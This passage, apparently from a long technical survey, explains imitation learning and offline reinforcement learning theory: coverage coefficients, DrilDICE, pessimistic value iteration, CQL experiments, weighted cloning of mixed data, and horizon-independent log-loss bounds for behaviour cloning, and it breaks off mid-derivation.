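The coverage coefficient measures the discrepancy between the demonstrator's runs and the recordings. It is 10 here because the starting state is ten times as common in the runs as in the recordings. Multiplying the measured error rate by the coefficient restores a valid bound of 10. Someone who knew the true proportions could also correct the training loss by weighting each recording accordingly.

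Seo and colleagues deal with the case where nobody knows the true proportions. Their method, DrilDICE, trains the policy against the worst plausible weighting of the states:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(\pi(s),\pi_E(s))\big]-\lambda\,D_f(d\,\|\,d^{\text{data}}).$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, and the second term penalises weightings far from the data. Without further limits, the worst weighting could put all its weight on one badly predicted state. DrilDICE therefore allows only distributions that some policy could produce in the environment. It uses the recorded transitions to check that the probability of being in a state matches the probability of starting or arriving there. The demonstrator's distribution meets this condition. If it is also close enough to the data to be included, $H^2$ times the worst-case error again bounds the imitation gap.

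In a small grid world with four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised the third room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. The standard clone then predicted the right action in 26 of that room's 27 states but did worse elsewhere. On a scale where the demonstrator scores 100, the worst quarter of the clone's runs averaged 55, compared with 80 for DrilDICE. They used a simplified function as the policy because a full table could learn each state separately, and the proportions would then matter little with enough data. They also added one example of every state to the recordings, since no weighting can restore a missing state.

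DrilDICE's advantage over standard cloning varied on simulated running robots. When most of the data came from states close to one reference point, a two-legged walker scored 78 with DrilDICE and 30 with standard cloning. When the recordings came mostly from late in each run, a robot called HalfCheetah scored 6 with DrilDICE and 2 with standard cloning. Those scores rose to 77 and 73 when the recordings came mostly from early in the run, which is consistent with the quadratic bound because it gives more weight to early mistakes.

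### Widening the support in a driving simulator

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that additional driving data brought diminishing returns in the simulator CARLA and could lower performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, which come to dominate the training loss if rare situations do not accumulate as fast. For example, cars waiting at a red light stay still in almost every recorded frame, and the clone learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

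*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small project that set out to widen the range of situations in the data. A policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving followed the road, but roughly one run in ten ended in a collision. Kieto moved on to several hours of more varied recordings, and then wrote a program that listed every starting point on the map and the turns possible at the next junction. The simulator's autopilot drove from each point for 30 seconds, with the car's starting position shifted by up to 25 centimetres and its heading by up to 3 degrees. The program kept a recording only if the car had made a turn whose quota was not yet filled. This produced 448 recordings totalling 3.3 hours.

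Kieto reports that the resulting policy drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although the data contained no recoveries from such large deviations. Kieto reports these as observations, without measured success rates. Kieto also did not train the same network on the earlier data for comparison, so the improvement may not come from the wider support.

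Although the recordings were balanced by turn, 89% of the training examples still showed straight driving, because cars spend most of a 30-second recording approaching and leaving the junction. The policy's squared error was about twice as large on right turns as on straight road. Some actions were also outside the support of the demonstrations. The autopilot ignored traffic lights and met no other cars, so more recordings of this kind would not teach the policy when to stop at a red light.

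## When rewards are recorded along with actions, 2021 to 2023

Recorded rewards show how well each action turned out, which more varied recordings of actions alone do not. In the three-action task, a learner that sees the rewards can recover the 0.18 points lost through poor choices among the recorded actions, but not the 0.10 points lost because one action is missing from the recordings.

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states. The goal is the best possible policy rather than the demonstrator's, so the bounds are usually on the value bias.

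### Coverage of the optimal policy

Much of the earlier theory assumed that the data cover every state and action, including ones no sensible policy would visit. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) assumed only that the data cover an optimal policy. They measured this with the coverage coefficient for the optimal policy, $C^\star$, which is the largest value of $d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, where $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that a recorded step has state $s$ and action $a$.

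Since $\mu$ is at least $d^{\pi^\star}/C^\star$ everywhere, the data are equivalent to a mixture in which a share $1/C^\star$ follows the optimal policy's distribution and the rest can follow any distribution. At $C^\star=1$, all the data are optimal demonstrations. At $C^\star=1.1$, up to 9% of the data can come from elsewhere, and at $C^\star=10$, up to 90% can.

If the data are a demonstrator's own runs and no reward is negative, the demonstrator earns at least $1/C^\star$ of the optimal value. The demonstrator that gives way at 90% of junctions earns exactly this minimum.

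### Pessimism in a single decision

Suppose the task is a single choice among several actions, and the data are $N$ recordings of an action and its reward. The obvious rule of taking the action with the highest average reward can fail badly. For example, suppose the best action always earns 0.5, and each of ten others earns 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Of 100 recordings, 90 show the best action and each of the others appears once. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the rare actions earned 1 on its only trial, and the rule then picks such an action. Larger datasets do not rule out this kind of failure. For any $N$ of at least 500, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a task with $C^\star\le1.1$ on which the rule loses nearly 0.3 on average.

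Their remedy is to be pessimistic about actions with few recordings:

1. Count the recordings $N(a)$ of each action and compute its average reward $\hat r(a)$.
2. Compute a penalty $b(a)=\sqrt{\log(2|A|/\delta)/(2N(a))}$, where $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of error. An action with no recordings gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.
3. Take the action with the highest $\hat r(a)-b(a)$.

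The difference $\hat r(a)-b(a)$ is a lower confidence bound, meaning that the action's true value is very probably higher. With $\delta=0.01$ in the example, the best action has a bound of $0.5-0.21=0.29$, while a rare action that gave a reward of 1 on its only trial has a bound of $1-1.96=-0.96$.

The guarantee takes one line. If every average is within its penalty of the true value $r(a)$, the chosen action $\hat a$ satisfies

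$$r(\hat a)\ge\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\ge\hat r(a^\star)-b(a^\star)\ge r(a^\star)-2b(a^\star).$$

The loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best action $a^\star$, however little data there are on the others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives this as the general reason why pessimism needs coverage of just one good policy. The best action is recorded about $N/C^\star$ times, so the average loss is of order $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$, up to logarithms. The same argument works for any other action that the data cover, which is how the learner gets 0.9 in the three-action task even though $C^\star$ is infinite there.

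When $C^\star$ is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data, and a learner can take the most frequent action and ignore the rewards. This rule is cloning with the 0-1 loss. Its expected loss falls exponentially with $N$, and at $C^\star=1.1$ it is at most 0.000016 after 20 recordings. When $C^\star$ is above 2, the rule can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty gives the pessimistic rule the best rate in both ranges. A very large penalty turns it into the most-frequent-action rule, and a penalty near zero turns it into the highest-average rule.

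With two or more states, taking the most frequent action is no longer safe even if $C^\star$ is below 2, because the bad recordings may be concentrated in a few states. On some tasks this rule loses at least $C^\star-1$ per decision with unlimited data. The pessimistic rule has a loss of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|(C^\star-1)}{N}}+\frac{|S|}{N},$$

and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The second term is the missing mass again, from states where the data never show the best action. The first comes from states where the best action doesn't clearly outnumber the others, and such states have a total probability of order $C^\star-1$. Elsewhere the best action's much smaller penalty decides the matter. With 22 states, 10,000 recordings and all constants set to 1, the loss is 0.002 at $C^\star=1$, 0.017 at 1.1 and 0.049 at 2.

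### Pessimism over many steps

For longer tasks, Rashidinejad and colleagues build the penalty into value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. Their algorithm, VI-LCB, works as follows:

1. Split the data into batches. Start with a value $V_0$ of zero for every state and with the most frequent action in the first batch as the policy.
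2. In each round $t$, use a new batch to estimate the average reward $\hat r_t(s,a)$ and the probabilities $\hat P_t$ of the next states.
3. Compute a pessimistic value for every state and action,

$$Q_t(s,a)=\hat r_t(s,a)-b_t(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s'),$$

where $b_t$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recordings of $a$ in $s$.

4. Find the action with the highest $Q_t$ in each state. Adopt it, and its value, only if that value is higher than the state's previous one.

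As long as the penalties cover the estimation errors, the calculated value never exceeds what the current policy would earn. After about $\log N/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, the gap to the optimum is at most twice the penalties an optimal policy would incur on its own runs, plus a negligible term. Penalties in states that an optimal policy never visits therefore do not increase this bound.

Up to logarithmic factors, the gap in value is of order $\sqrt{|S|C^\star/((1-\gamma)^5N)}$ for any $C^\star$, and it falls to $|S|/((1-\gamma)^4N)$ if $C^\star$ is within order $1/((1-\gamma)N)$ of 1. The algorithm achieves this faster rate, which is typical of cloning, with no input indicating that the data come from a near-optimal demonstrator. For $C^\star$ between that range and about 1.1, the proven upper bound depends on $C^\star$, while the lower bound depends on $C^\star-1$. Rashidinejad and colleagues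 conjectured that the algorithm is optimal there too.

Their rate also depended more strongly on the horizon than necessary. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) removed the excess with a penalty based on the estimated variance of the next state's value. With $\gamma=0.99$, 22 states, $C^\star=2$ and all constants set to 1, limiting the value bias to one point takes 440 billion recorded steps under the older bound and 44 million under the newer one.

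### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two on tasks where a run can earn at most 1, such as those with a single reward for success. With $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, their bounds on the value bias, up to logarithms, are

$$\text{cloning: }\ \frac{(C^\star-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N},\qquad\text{pessimistic learning: }\ \sqrt{\frac{C^\star|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^\star|S|H}{N}.$$

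When $C^\star=1$, cloning has the better bound, and no method can improve on it in the worst case. The loss then comes entirely from states missing from the data, where recorded rewards don't help a learner choose an action.

When $C^\star$ exceeds 1, cloning has a loss that more data cannot remove, but the bound exaggerates it. At $H=100$, the bound's first term exceeds the largest possible reward once $C^\star$ passes 1.02, whereas a demonstrator whose own runs make up the data can fall short of the optimal policy by at most $1-1/C^\star$. Replacing that term with this smaller figure, for 22 states and $C^\star=1.01$, gives a bound of 0.012 for cloning and 0.049 for pessimistic learning at a million recordings. At 100 million, the bounds are 0.010 for cloning and 0.005 for pessimistic learning. A small imperfection in the demonstrator therefore favours offline reinforcement learning only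 if there is a lot of data. A change in the starting states between recording and use also raises $C^\star$, even if the demonstrator is optimal.

Kumar and colleagues' other argument concerns critical states, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot can reach for an object in many ways but has to be precise when it closes its gripper. A clone tries to reproduce the demonstrator's choices everywhere, while a learner with rewards can settle on any good way of reaching. Kumar and colleagues prove that if every policy spends at most a fraction $1/H$ of its time in critical states, about one step per run, a form of offline reinforcement learning does at least as well as cloning, up to constants. However, the proof requires the data to contain every action in every state many times, and careful demonstrations don't provide this. The argument also shows no advantage for reinforcement learning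 when every state is critical, as along a cliff edge.

They also argue that a learner with rewards can do better with noisy data than a clone does with the same amount of optimal data, because the noisy runs show what happens after a mistake. They state that the gap then grows as $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. But the setting that gives $\sqrt H$ makes the bound uninformative, because it exceeds 1, the most a run can earn. A different setting in the same formula gives an informative bound of order $(H/N)^{1/4}+C^\star|S|/N$ if the data cover the optimal policy's common states and actions well enough.

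### The 2022 experiments and what came after

Kumar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. The tasks included guiding a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze), using camera images to move objects with a robot arm, and controlling a simulated hand from human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent. Every column uses demonstrator data except the last, where CQL learned from the same amount of data, including a noisy demonstrator's failed attempts.

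| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm: open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Arm: close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Arm: pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Hand: hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
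| Hand: door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |

Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on nine of the eleven tasks with demonstrator data. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL using only the recordings. When the value estimates became extremely negative, a sign of overfitting, they randomly switched off 40% of the value network's units during training. When the estimates were stable, they added a different regulariser that lets the network use more of its capacity. They reported the best version of cloning from the whole of training, which gave it an advantage too. The clearest gains on demonstrator data were on the arm tasks. Several other differences were within the variation between three training runs.

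The noisy data made a much larger difference. On seven Atari games, CQL with noisy data also beat a form of cloning that uses rewards to improve on the demonstrator's policy once. Repeated improvement can combine the good parts of different runs, including failed ones, into a policy that does better than any single run.

Later experiments weakened the case for offline reinforcement learning on long tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained three standard offline methods and a modern form of cloning on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None solved all four simulated robot tasks, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger was not enough either. Value estimates are usually trained to match other value estimates one step later, so errors build up over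 the horizon, much as a clone's mistakes do. Updating from rewards several steps ahead worked much better. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that performance often depends less on the value estimates than on how the policy is derived from them and how well it copes with new states.

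*MAC-v2* (2026) still describes cloning as a strong baseline that offline methods struggle to beat on robot data that is mostly successful demonstrations. For language models, *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) proves that training with rewards or a checker can beat copying a demonstrator's answers by a factor of order $\sqrt H$, but only for some starting models.

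### Extra runs without rewards

Weaker policies' runs can help even if nobody recorded rewards, because they show where actions lead. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021), the learner has a few state-action pairs from the demonstrator and many recorded transitions from a weaker policy. The method, MILO, first fits a model $\hat P$ of the dynamics to the transitions. It then looks for a policy whose simulated runs resemble the demonstrator's:

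$$\min_{\pi}\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi,\hat P}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[f(s,a)\big].$$

Here $f$ is the cost function that best separates the policy from the demonstrator, and $b$ is a penalty for entering states where the model is unreliable. In practice, MILO trains several neural networks to predict the next state and uses their largest disagreement as the penalty.

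With $n_E$ demonstrator pairs, the imitation gap is at most

$$8H^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\min(\sigma,1)\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_E}},$$

where $\sigma$ bounds the model's error and $\mathcal F$ is the set of cost functions considered. The demonstrator data appear only in the second term, which is linear in $H$. The factor $H^2$ multiplies an error that more of the cheap data can reduce, provided those data cover the demonstrator's states and actions. This resembles the advantage of knowing the dynamics in a table of states, except that the learner has to estimate them. The guarantee is very cautious. With 22 states, two actions, $H=100$, a coverage coefficient of 10 and constants set to 1, bringing the first term down to one point takes almost a trillion transitions.

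A million samples from weaker policies were enough for MILO to beat cloning on five simulated robots and come close to the demonstrator on three of them. The weaker policies earned between 25% and 66% of the demonstrator's reward. Chang and colleagues had deliberately made cloning difficult by giving it only scattered state-action pairs, because they said it usually succeeds on these robots with one complete run. MILO depended heavily on the data's coverage. When they roughly halved the weaker policy's performance, MILO's score on HalfCheetah fell from 96% of the demonstrator's to 1%. On a four-legged robot, the same change lowered the score only from 102% to 99%, but using data from random actions lowered it to 21%.

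### Cloning a mixture of good and weak runs

A simpler way to use extra runs is to add them to the demonstrations and clone everything. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (2023), showed what this costs. If a fraction $\eta$ of $N$ runs comes from the demonstrator and the rest from a weaker policy $\pi_\beta$, the average imitation gap is at most of order

$$(1-\eta)\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_\beta)\big]+\frac{|S|H^2\log N}{N}.$$

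The first term does not shrink with more data. Even with unlimited runs, the clone reproduces the mixture's action frequencies in every state at every step, so it earns the mixture's average reward, $\eta J(\pi_E)+(1-\eta)J(\pi_\beta)$. Suppose the demonstrator gives way at all ten junctions, another driver never does, and the demonstrator provides a tenth of the runs. The clone gives way 10% of the time and scores 1 on average, while a clone of the demonstrator alone scores 10.

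The remedy is to weight each example by its frequency in the demonstrator's runs divided by its frequency in the combined data. At the junctions, giving way gets a weight of 10 and driving on a weight of 0. To estimate the weights, Li and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the combined data. If the classifier assigns probability $c$ to an example being a demonstration, the example's weight is $c/(1-c)$.

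The classifier has to generalise. If it treats every state and action separately, a good action that appears only in the extra data gets a weight of zero, and the method reduces to cloning the demonstrations alone. If suitable features separate demonstrator-like examples from the rest, Li and colleagues prove an imitation gap of order

$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N_E+N_S/C},$$

where $N_E$ and $N_S$ are the expected numbers of demonstrator and extra runs, and $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the demonstrator relative to the extra data. With $C=20$, a thousand extra runs are worth 50 demonstrations. The theorem does not show how to find such features, and it needs a weight threshold that is hard to know in advance. The experiments used neural networks and a threshold of zero.

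The table gives average scores, scaled so that the demonstrator scores 100 and random actions score 0. The good extra data came from an agent's training history. The corrupted data included random action labels.

| Training method | Four robots, good extra data | Four robots, corrupted | Five Atari games, good extra data | Five Atari games, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning demonstrations only | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
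| Cloning everything | 92 | 35 | 50 | 27 |
| Weighted cloning | 94 | 69 | 50 | 36 |

Weighting made little difference when the extra data were good. The robots' corrupted set also contained ten clean demonstrator runs, while the original demonstrations had only one, so some of the gain from 38 to 69 comes from finding additional demonstrations. An earlier weighting method did better on two of the four robots with corrupted data.

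Such methods depend on the classifier. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that it often fails early in training or when data are scarce. Even an accurate classifier gives little weight to good actions that the demonstrator would not have taken. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) therefore weights examples by advantage, the amount by which an action improves on the policy's usual choice.

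Robot developers now use advantages to train large models on mixed data. *RL Token* (2026) describes RECAP, a system that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, and gives more weight to high-advantage actions. RECAP more than doubled the rate at which robots completed long tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, but it collected new robot runs between rounds of training. *ALIGN* (2026) trained on a mixture of standard demonstrations and runs full of retries. It warns that noisy advantage estimates can weaken the signal, and that the policy may barely respond to the signal if it is given only in a text prompt.

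## How the log loss changed the picture, 2024

Most clones learn from actions alone, without rewards or extra runs from weaker policies, and the general bound on their imitation gap still grew with $H^2$. In 2024, Foster and colleagues asked whether that growth came from the problem itself or from earlier analyses. They proved a bound that depends on the reward range $R$ and the size of the policy class, with no separate factor of $H$. It applies to ordinary cloning with the log loss on any task, provided that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy.

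The older bound combines two steps. With a deterministic demonstrator and $n$ recorded runs, the clone's error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, is at most of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$. The imitation gap is then at most $RH\varepsilon$, so

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim RH\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

which is quadratic in $H$ when every step can earn a point. One might hope that longer runs, which contain more recorded actions, would lower the error rate in proportion. In general they don't, because the steps of a run depend on each other. If a car starts on a motorway and stays there, its hundredth recorded action adds little to what the first one showed about motorways, and nothing about mountain roads.

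### Maximum likelihood over whole runs

Because log-loss cloning is maximum likelihood estimation over whole runs, each run counts as one observation, and classical results apply to the distribution of runs. For a finite class $\Pi$ that contains $\pi_E$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof compares how well each policy explains the recorded runs $o^1,\dots,o^n$. For a policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, define

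$$Z_\pi=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(o^i)}{\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}(o^i)}}.$$

Each factor of $Z_\pi$ has mean $\sum_o\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(o)\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}(o)}=1-\tfrac12D_H^2$ over the demonstrator's runs. The runs are independent, so $Z_\pi$ has mean $(1-\tfrac12D_H^2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $Z_\pi$ reaches $|\Pi|/\delta$ times its mean is at most $\delta/|\Pi|$ for each policy, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ no policy in the class reaches that level. The clone has $Z\ge1$ because the class contains the demonstrator's policy and the clone fits the recordings at least as well. Hence $1\le(|\Pi|/\delta)\,e^{-nD_H^2/2}$, which rearranges to the bound $D_H^2\le\tfrac{2}{n}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$.

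The KL divergence would be harder to bound in this way because it can be infinite. A guarantee would have to assume that every policy in the class gives every action some minimum probability. The Hellinger result also holds for stochastic demonstrators, and later work reuses it widely. For example, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) applies it to continuous actions rounded to a finite set.

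### The chance of any disagreement in a run

For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le4R\,D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big).$$

If total variation replaced the squared Hellinger distance, this would follow immediately because a run earns at most $R$. The square matters because $D_H^2$ falls as $1/n$.

The proof uses $\rho(\pi,\pi')$, the probability that two policies choose different actions at least once during a run. The run follows $\pi$, and at every state it reaches we also draw an action from $\pi'$ without carrying it out. Three facts about $\rho$ give the theorem.

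First, $\rho(\pi,\pi')=\rho(\pi',\pi)$. The probability that the two policies agree throughout is

$$1-\rho(\pi,\pi')=\sum_{s_{1:H},\,a_{1:H}}P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)\,\pi'_h(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h),$$

and exchanging $\pi$ and $\pi'$ leaves this unchanged. As long as the two agree, the environment receives the same actions whichever of them is in control.

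Switching from the demonstrator's states to the clone's doesn't change the chance that the two disagree at some point during a drive. In the two-step drive, the clone swerved with probability 0.1 when in lane and always drove straight on from the verge. Its error rate at step 2 was 0.10 over the demonstrator's states and 0.19 over its own, since it also errs whenever it is on the verge. But the chance of any disagreement during the drive is $1-0.9^2=0.19$ over either set of states, because further mistakes on the verge add nothing to it once the clone has swerved.

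Second, the imitation gap is at most $R\rho(\pi_E,\hat\pi)$, because only runs with a disagreement can add to the gap, and each has a total reward of at most $R$. The same counting argument gave $H^2\varepsilon$ for random demonstrators, with $H\varepsilon$ in place of $\rho$. In the two-step drive, the bound is $2\times0.19=0.38$, and the true gap is 0.29.

Third, $\rho\le D_H^2$ if the demonstrator is deterministic. A run in which the clone departs from the demonstrator has probability zero under the demonstrator, so it adds its whole probability under the clone, $(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}(o)}-0)^2$, to the squared Hellinger distance. Such runs have total probability $\rho$ under the clone, which gives the bound. Foster and colleagues use an intermediate distance and get a factor of 4 in this step, which explains the 4 in their theorem, but the direct argument shows that a factor of 1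 is enough.

If the clone is deterministic too, $D_H^2$ is exactly $2\rho$. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact to calculate the distance without listing every possible run. When the states fit in a table, the calculation keeps only the transitions that start in states where the two policies agree, then raises the resulting matrix to the power $H$. The result gives the probability of completing a run without a disagreement.

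Combining the theorem with the maximum likelihood bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a class of one million policies, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 recorded runs, the logarithm in the bound is 17.5. The imitation gap is therefore at most $8\times17.5/10{,}000\approx0.014$, whether the task takes ten decisions or ten thousand. The sharper constant lowers this bound to 0.0034. The older bound for a task of 1,000 decisions is about 1.7, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1. The gap to the optimal policy is the imitation gap plus the demonstrator's own gap to that policy.

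### Why this does not contradict the quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, and so is their three-state example, in which the clone loses $H^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the clone has a 0.1 chance of disagreeing with the demonstrator anywhere in a run, so $R\rho$ is 10, which equals the clone's loss. The two bounds therefore match for this clone, but they differ in how many recordings are needed to rule it out.

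On the demonstrator's states, a deterministic clone's error rate per step and its chance of any disagreement satisfy

$$\frac{\rho}{H}\le\varepsilon\le\rho.$$

The error rate $\varepsilon$ ranges from $\rho/H$, when every bad run contains a single disagreement, as in the three-state example, to $\rho$, when every bad run is wrong at every step. Recordings of $n$ runs rule out policies whose $\rho$ is much above $\log|\Pi|/n$, because such a policy would probably have disagreed with one of the runs. In the first case, the remaining policies have an $\varepsilon$ of at most about $\log|\Pi|/(nH)$, so even $H^2\varepsilon$ is only linear in $H$. In the second case, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as $\log|\Pi|/n$, but the loss is then $H\varepsilon$. The older argument combined the largest possible error rate, from the second case, with the largest possible loss per error, from the first, although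 no policy has both.

The remaining term, $\log|\Pi|$, can contain a factor of $H$. If a policy applies the same rule at every step, as most neural networks do, the size of the class need not depend on the length of the task. With 22 states and two actions, there are $2^{22}$ deterministic policies of this kind, and $\log|\Pi|$ is 15. If the policy may use a separate table at each of 100 steps, $\log|\Pi|$ is 1,525. The entries below are $R\log|\Pi|/n$ for 10,000 runs, with constants set to 1.

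| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One point per run, $R=1$ | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| One point per step, $R=100$ | 0.15 | 15 |

The bottom right cell is of order $|S|H^2/n$, which Rajaraman and colleagues had proved unavoidable for tables with separate entries. Their earlier result for linear rules with shared weights had already suggested the bound in the cell to its left. Foster and colleagues extended that result to arbitrary finite classes and to the training method used in practice.

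For infinite policy classes, the bound uses the number of policies needed to approximate every member closely, with a precision that becomes finer as $H$ grows. For a softmax rule with $d$ weights, which turns weighted sums of features into action probabilities, $D_H^2$ is of order $d\log(Hn)/n$, so it grows only logarithmically with the horizon. For classes without a fixed number of parameters, the dependence on $H$ can be polynomial. Counting every possible setting of a large network's weights gives a bound too loose to be useful. A million 32-bit weights allow up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and the bound would fall below $R$ only after about 180 million runs. For neural networks, the theorem shows how the gap should depend on the horizon but gives no usable figure for its size.

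### What the log loss itself contributes

Part of the improvement comes from counting errors per run, which also works with the 0-1 loss. Suppose that $\Pi$ contains only deterministic policies, including the demonstrator's. Minimising the 0-1 loss then yields a policy that agrees with every recorded action. A policy that disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $x$ of runs matches all $n$ recorded runs with probability $(1-x)^n\le e^{-nx}$, so with probability $1-\delta$ every policy that matches them all has $\rho\le\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The imitation gap is at most $R$ times this bound. Foster and colleagues include this result and note that it was new.

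Foster and colleagues add that the guarantee for the 0-1 loss breaks down if training stops short of a perfect fit. A 0-1 error rate of $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per step can reduce total reward by $RH\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, whereas an excess log loss of $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ over the best possible value reduces it by only order $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. However, they sum the excess log loss over all the steps of a run, so if training leaves a fixed excess at every step, the sum grows with $H$ and the factor of $H$ returns. A developer can see when this is happening, because the total log loss in training is the quantity in the theoretical bound. The log loss also works for demonstrators that act at random, whose behaviour the 0-1 loss can badly distort.

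### Demonstrators that act at random

The chance of any disagreement is no use when the demonstrator varies its actions. If it turns left or right with equal probability, even a perfect clone draws a different action half the time. Foster and colleagues use the demonstrator's variance instead:

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\pi_E}\Big[\big(V_h^{\pi_E}(s_h)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,a_h)\big)^2\Big].$$

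This measures how far the demonstrator's own random choices move the reward it can expect. Up to constants and logarithms of $n$, the imitation gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a deterministic demonstrator, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one with an extra factor of $\log n$. In general, $\sigma^2$ is at most the variance of the total reward, so it never exceeds $R^2$ and adds no hidden dependence on the horizon. It is often much smaller than $R^2$. The demonstrator that gives way 90% of the time at each of ten junctions has $\sigma^2=10\times0.9\times0.1=0.9$, compared with $R^2=100$. With a million policies, 10,000 runs and constants set to 1, the first term is 0.04 points, whereas $\sigma^2=100$ would make it 0.41. Halving the first term takes four times as many runs.

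The proof starts from a general inequality for changing from one distribution to another. For any function $f$ of a run,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|\le\sqrt{2\big(\mathbb{E}_P[f^2]+\mathbb{E}_Q[f^2]\big)\,D_H^2(P,Q)}.$$

It follows from writing $P-Q$ as $(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)(\sqrt P+\sqrt Q)$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let $f$ be the sum over a run of $V_h^{\pi_E}(s_h)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,a_h)$, which is the total value the chosen actions lose relative to the demonstrator's average. By the performance difference lemma, the mean of $f$ over the clone's runs is the imitation gap. Over the demonstrator's runs, $f$ has mean zero and mean square $\sigma^2$.

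That leaves the mean square over the clone's runs, where $f$ could in principle be as large as $H$ times the cost of one action. Foster and colleagues show that over the demonstrator's runs, the running total of $f$ very rarely leaves a range of order $R$, up to a logarithm. They then analyse a policy that follows the clone until the total first leaves this range, and then follows the demonstrator. Since $f$ stays bounded until the switch, the second term of the final bound has a factor of $R$ instead of $H$.

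The slower rate is unavoidable. In the example that proves it, a run consists of blocks of $K$ steps, and at the start of each block the demonstrator chooses between two lanes. It prefers one of them slightly, with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$. One lane pays a point per step for the rest of the block and the other pays nothing, but the recordings don't show which. A learner that takes one lane too often loses if the other is the one that pays, so its only safe course is to match the demonstrator's frequency. From $n$ runs it sees $nH/K$ choices, which leave the frequency uncertain by about $\sqrt{K/(nH)}$. Over $H$ steps this comes to

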